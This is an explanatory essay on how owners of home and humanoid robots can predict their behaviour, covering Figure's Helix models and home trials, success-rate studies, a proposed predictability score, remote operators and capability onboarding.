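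Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot whose body controller learned from recordings of human motion and from reinforcement learning in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The controller's training therefore included a reward, presumably for moving well and staying upright. A separate policy turns input from the cameras, touch sensors and joints into commands for the whole robot, down to individual fingers. Even a full account of the controller's reward would be unlikely to explain why the robot picked up one towel before another.

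The company's next model, Helix 2.5, learned first from videos of people's everyday activities and then from separate data for each chore. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes how contributors bring unfamiliar objects and their own "idiosyncratic way of completing a task". This variety helps a robot cope with new homes, but it also means that the robot's habits come from thousands of people with different priorities. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that robots could navigate cluttered spaces after training only on first-person videos of people.

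Figure also used small runs of this training to predict the test loss of its largest run to four decimal places, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). The error was 0.54% of the variation across the whole range of runs. But the loss is an average over many recorded actions, so even with a perfect forecast of it, an owner wouldn't know whether the robot will manage to make her bed.

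Some developers add a reward after imitation learning. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that learned first from demonstrations and then from its own attempts. A second network learned to forecast how close the robot was to succeeding, and training favoured actions that improved on the forecast. A user who knew this could infer that training favoured finishing the task, but she could not tell how close the robot would pass to a vase unless breaking the vase had counted as a failure.

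### What developers could explain instead

Without a complete reward function, developers can still give users information that helps them predict what a robot will do. The table gives invented examples for a robot that loads a dishwasher.

| Information | What the user might learn | How she might still be surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The robot is following "load the mugs" | It mistakes a vase for a mug |
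| Plan | It will pick up the blue mug next | Its hand closes on the glass beside the mug |
| Learned reward model | Training favoured a full rack and no breakages | The policy learned something else from that training |
| Uncertainty | It expects to succeed with 60% of mugs | Her mugs are unlike those it trained on |
| Tested limits | It loaded 45 of 50 mugs and none of 10 wine glasses | Her dishwasher differs from the one in the test |

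Some robots already produce a plan that people can read. The model in Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) puts the next step into words before it works out the movements. Other models take generated pictures of intermediate goals as part of their instructions, and a user could see from the picture what result the robot is working toward. She would know only one step of the plan, but she could stop the robot before it put the wrong thing in the oven. A plan in words is useful only if the movements follow it, so developers would need to measure how often they do.

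Tested limits are the most direct evidence of competence, particularly when developers report different skills separately. NVIDIA publishes success rates for robot policies on three kinds of task. The leading policy in its table completed 89.3% of tasks involving procedures such as stacking, 86.2% of those involving relations such as counting or position, and 81.1% of those involving visual properties such as colour and size. The next policy completed between 50% and 56% of each kind. A buyer would therefore learn more from knowing which of the two policies her robot uses than from comparing its scores across skills.

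Developers can also change the robot's movements to match what people expect. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, an October 2026 proposal by Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), points out that an observer does not have to reproduce a robot's optimiser in her head to predict it. The researchers suggest collecting demonstrations of how people would want the robot to move, and treating these as evidence of what they would find predictable. They then score a movement of N steps as:

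predictability = (1/N) × log p(movement | goal, context)

Here p is the probability that people would expect this movement from a robot with that goal. Suppose a robot hands over a cup in 20 steps and people give each step a probability of 0.8. The score is −0.22. If one of the steps is a sudden lunge with a probability of 0.001, the score falls to −0.56. A mildly surprising robot, with a probability of 0.57 at every step, would get the same score, though most people would rather take a cup from that robot than from the one that lunged. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore recommend reporting rare and extreme behaviour as well as the average.

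### What people learn from success rates

Developers of robot foundation models most often publish a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task. Sheidlower and colleagues tested how people without robotics expertise interpret this figure. They recruited 112 people online and kept 101 in the study, most of whom had little or no experience with robots. Each participant considered 16 household tasks from published tests of robot arms, such as stacking cups and closing an oven door.

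For each task, participants saw a picture of the robot before it started and up to four pieces of information: the robot's estimated chance of success, the way it was most likely to fail, and the same two for a similar task. They rated their confidence in the robot, then watched it succeed or fail. The researchers picked successes and failures in proportion to the robot's real record.

| Information | Participants who found it useful | Did it significantly improve predictions? |
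|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate for the task | 79% | Yes |
| Estimated way of failing | 63% | No |
| Success rate on a similar task | 84% | No |
| Way of failing on a similar task | 71% | No |

Participants felt better informed with each kind of information. Higher success rates made them more comfortable with the robot, but descriptions of failures did not. Comfort is a poor measure of whether these descriptions are useful, because someone who learns that a robot may drop a pan lid can keep a hand near the lid but should not feel more relaxed.

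Participants who were given the estimated success rate predicted the outcome correctly 61.9% of the time, significantly more often than without it (p < 0.001). But someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time, which was the average success rate. Someone who predicted success only when the rate was above 50% would have been right 76% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because the researchers inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

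Participants valued the success rate on a similar task most, although it could be badly misleading. The robot put a can of soup in the refrigerator in 4 of 5 attempts, but a bottle of tea in only 1 of 5. Three people from the researchers' laboratory had judged these tasks the most alike in the skills required. In 5 of the 16 pairs, the two success rates differed by at least 60 percentage points. One participant recognised that the value of such data depends on how similar the tasks really are.

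Many of the rates also came from only five attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 50% would succeed in at least four of five attempts about 19% of the time, so "80%" may give users a false sense of precision. The study's estimates were as good as the published record because the researchers had relabelled real results as the robot's own forecasts. A robot that had to estimate its chances on an unfamiliar task would probably make worse estimates.

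When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its average estimated success rate was only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues consider this a possible sign of miscalibration. The sign is weak because only one of the 16 tasks had a success rate above 80%, and a participant who gave her highest rating only to the tasks with the highest success rates would have produced a similar average.

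The researchers also asked what else participants wanted to know. The most common request, from 38 of them, was for more of the same information. Others asked about the robot's strength, dexterity, sensors and speed, how much damage a failure could do, whether the robot could recover from one, and how it coped with changes in its surroundings. Eight wanted to watch it try the task repeatedly.

Another 14 people answered similar questions in a university lobby while a robot arm tried to put soup cans on a shelf and regularly failed. They raised more practical matters, including how much room the robot needed and what would happen if it dropped a can on a ceramic floor. The researchers sorted the requests into 18 categories, none of which concerned how the robot weighs one aim against another. But they had asked how to decide when a robot is reliable, which directs attention to competence,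 so people may still care about a robot's priorities.

### Humanoid robots in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure announced that robots running Helix 2.5 had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes new to the model. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. The objects were also new to the robots, and Figure did not adjust the model between homes.

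Infobae describes strict rules for success. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, spending at most a minute on each. The four corners of a folded towel had to be within an inch of one another. Partly finished tasks counted as failures, as did any attempt in which a person intervened for safety. Such rules make a robot look worse than some owners would find it. If a robot put away each of 15 toys correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would put away all 15 in only 54% of attempts.

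Figure also compared two policies with the same design and the same training data for the chores. The policy that had first learned from the human videos completed 56% of the tasks, and the one that started from random settings completed 9% (Levi gives 8.3%). The difference shows how little anyone can predict from a robot's goal alone. An owner who knew only that her robot was supposed to put every toy in the basket would have made the same prediction for both policies and been wrong about one of them most of the time.

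Even the 56% success rate is of limited use to an owner because it is an average, like that of the car that drove better on motorways than in town. Success rates of 90%, 56% and 22% on the three chores would give the same figure. At 56%, an attempt is worthwhile on average only if the harm from a failure is less than about 1.3 times the benefit of a success. That may be true when the failure is a badly folded towel, but probably not when it is a broken vase.

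These are the company's own numbers, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they had not gone through independent peer review. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had rented the homes. The robot may therefore not have had to work around a family, and its success rate could be lower with children and pets in the room. According to Market Business News, Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. On its product page, however, the company promises that the robot does laundry, cleaning and dishes "all autonomously". Someone who had read only that page would probably expect a success rate above 56%.

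The owner of a humanoid robot may also have to predict what a remote human supervisor will do. The robotics company 1X has been taking US orders for a home robot called NEO. Market Business News reports that 1X promises only basic autonomy at first, and that owners can schedule remote supervision by an expert for complicated or unfamiliar chores.

A remote operator may understand an odd request better than the robot does, but may also be new to the job or in a hurry. If the operator takes control of the robot, the owner has to predict what that person will do, and knowing how the robot was trained is little help. A company could help by showing clearly when someone has connected, what that person can see and who is controlling the robot.

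Remote help can also distort what an owner learns from experience. Suppose a robot completes 50% of the chores it attempts alone and 95% of those an operator helps with, and an operator helps with half of all chores. The owner sees it complete 72.5%. If she doesn't know which chores had help, she will overestimate what the robot can do alone by 22.5 percentage points. She might then ask it to clear away glasses when no operator is available.

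### First lessons, and robots that change

Pagliarani and colleagues propose capability onboarding, a set of structured first sessions in which owners experience what a robot can and cannot do before they use it unsupervised. They contrast this with partly automated cars, whose drivers often discover the limits by watching the car fail during their first few trips. In a first session, a humanoid might fold a towel, fail to fold a fitted sheet, and at some point stop and ask for help.

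They also want robots to share a standard set of signals for capabilities and limitations, like traffic signals. A person who had learned what "I may drop this" looks like on one robot could then recognise it on another. Manufacturers would have to agree on what each signal meant. If one robot showed a warning whenever its chance of success fell below 90% and another only below 50%, someone used to the first could see no warning on the second and assume it had at least a 90% chance of success, when the chance might be as low as 50%.

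The paper proposes a framework that has not yet been tested with users. Companies may also have little reason to adopt it, since a first session full of failures would work against their marketing. Pagliarani and colleagues note that makers of home robots use expressive faces, soft surfaces and carefully selected videos, which build trust before a customer has seen what the robot can do.

What a user learns in a good first session can also go out of date. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a learned policy may improve while its user still believes what she saw at the start, so she never asks for chores that the robot has since mastered. She can also overestimate a robot whose parts have worn out. Suppose a robot has dropped 2 of the 200 cups it has handed its owner, a success rate of 99%. Its gripper then wears until the rate is 90%, and it drops 2 of the next 20. If she judges by its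 whole record, 216 successes in 220, she estimates a success rate of 98%. She therefore expects it to drop about one cup in 55, although it now drops one in 10.

Pagliarani and colleagues think the most important case is the owner who comes to trust a robot too much after many routine handovers, which single-session studies cannot detect. They recommend comparing users' estimates of a robot's limits with measured values over repeated sessions, and recording how often people intervene or avoid the robot. Overestimates and underestimates need to be reported separately because they would cancel out in an average.

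Repeating the lesson after each software update would help with changes the company knows about. Wear is harder to address because it differs between robots. The robot could compare its recent handovers with its earlier ones and warn the owner when it starts to drop more cups, provided it can detect when it has dropped one.
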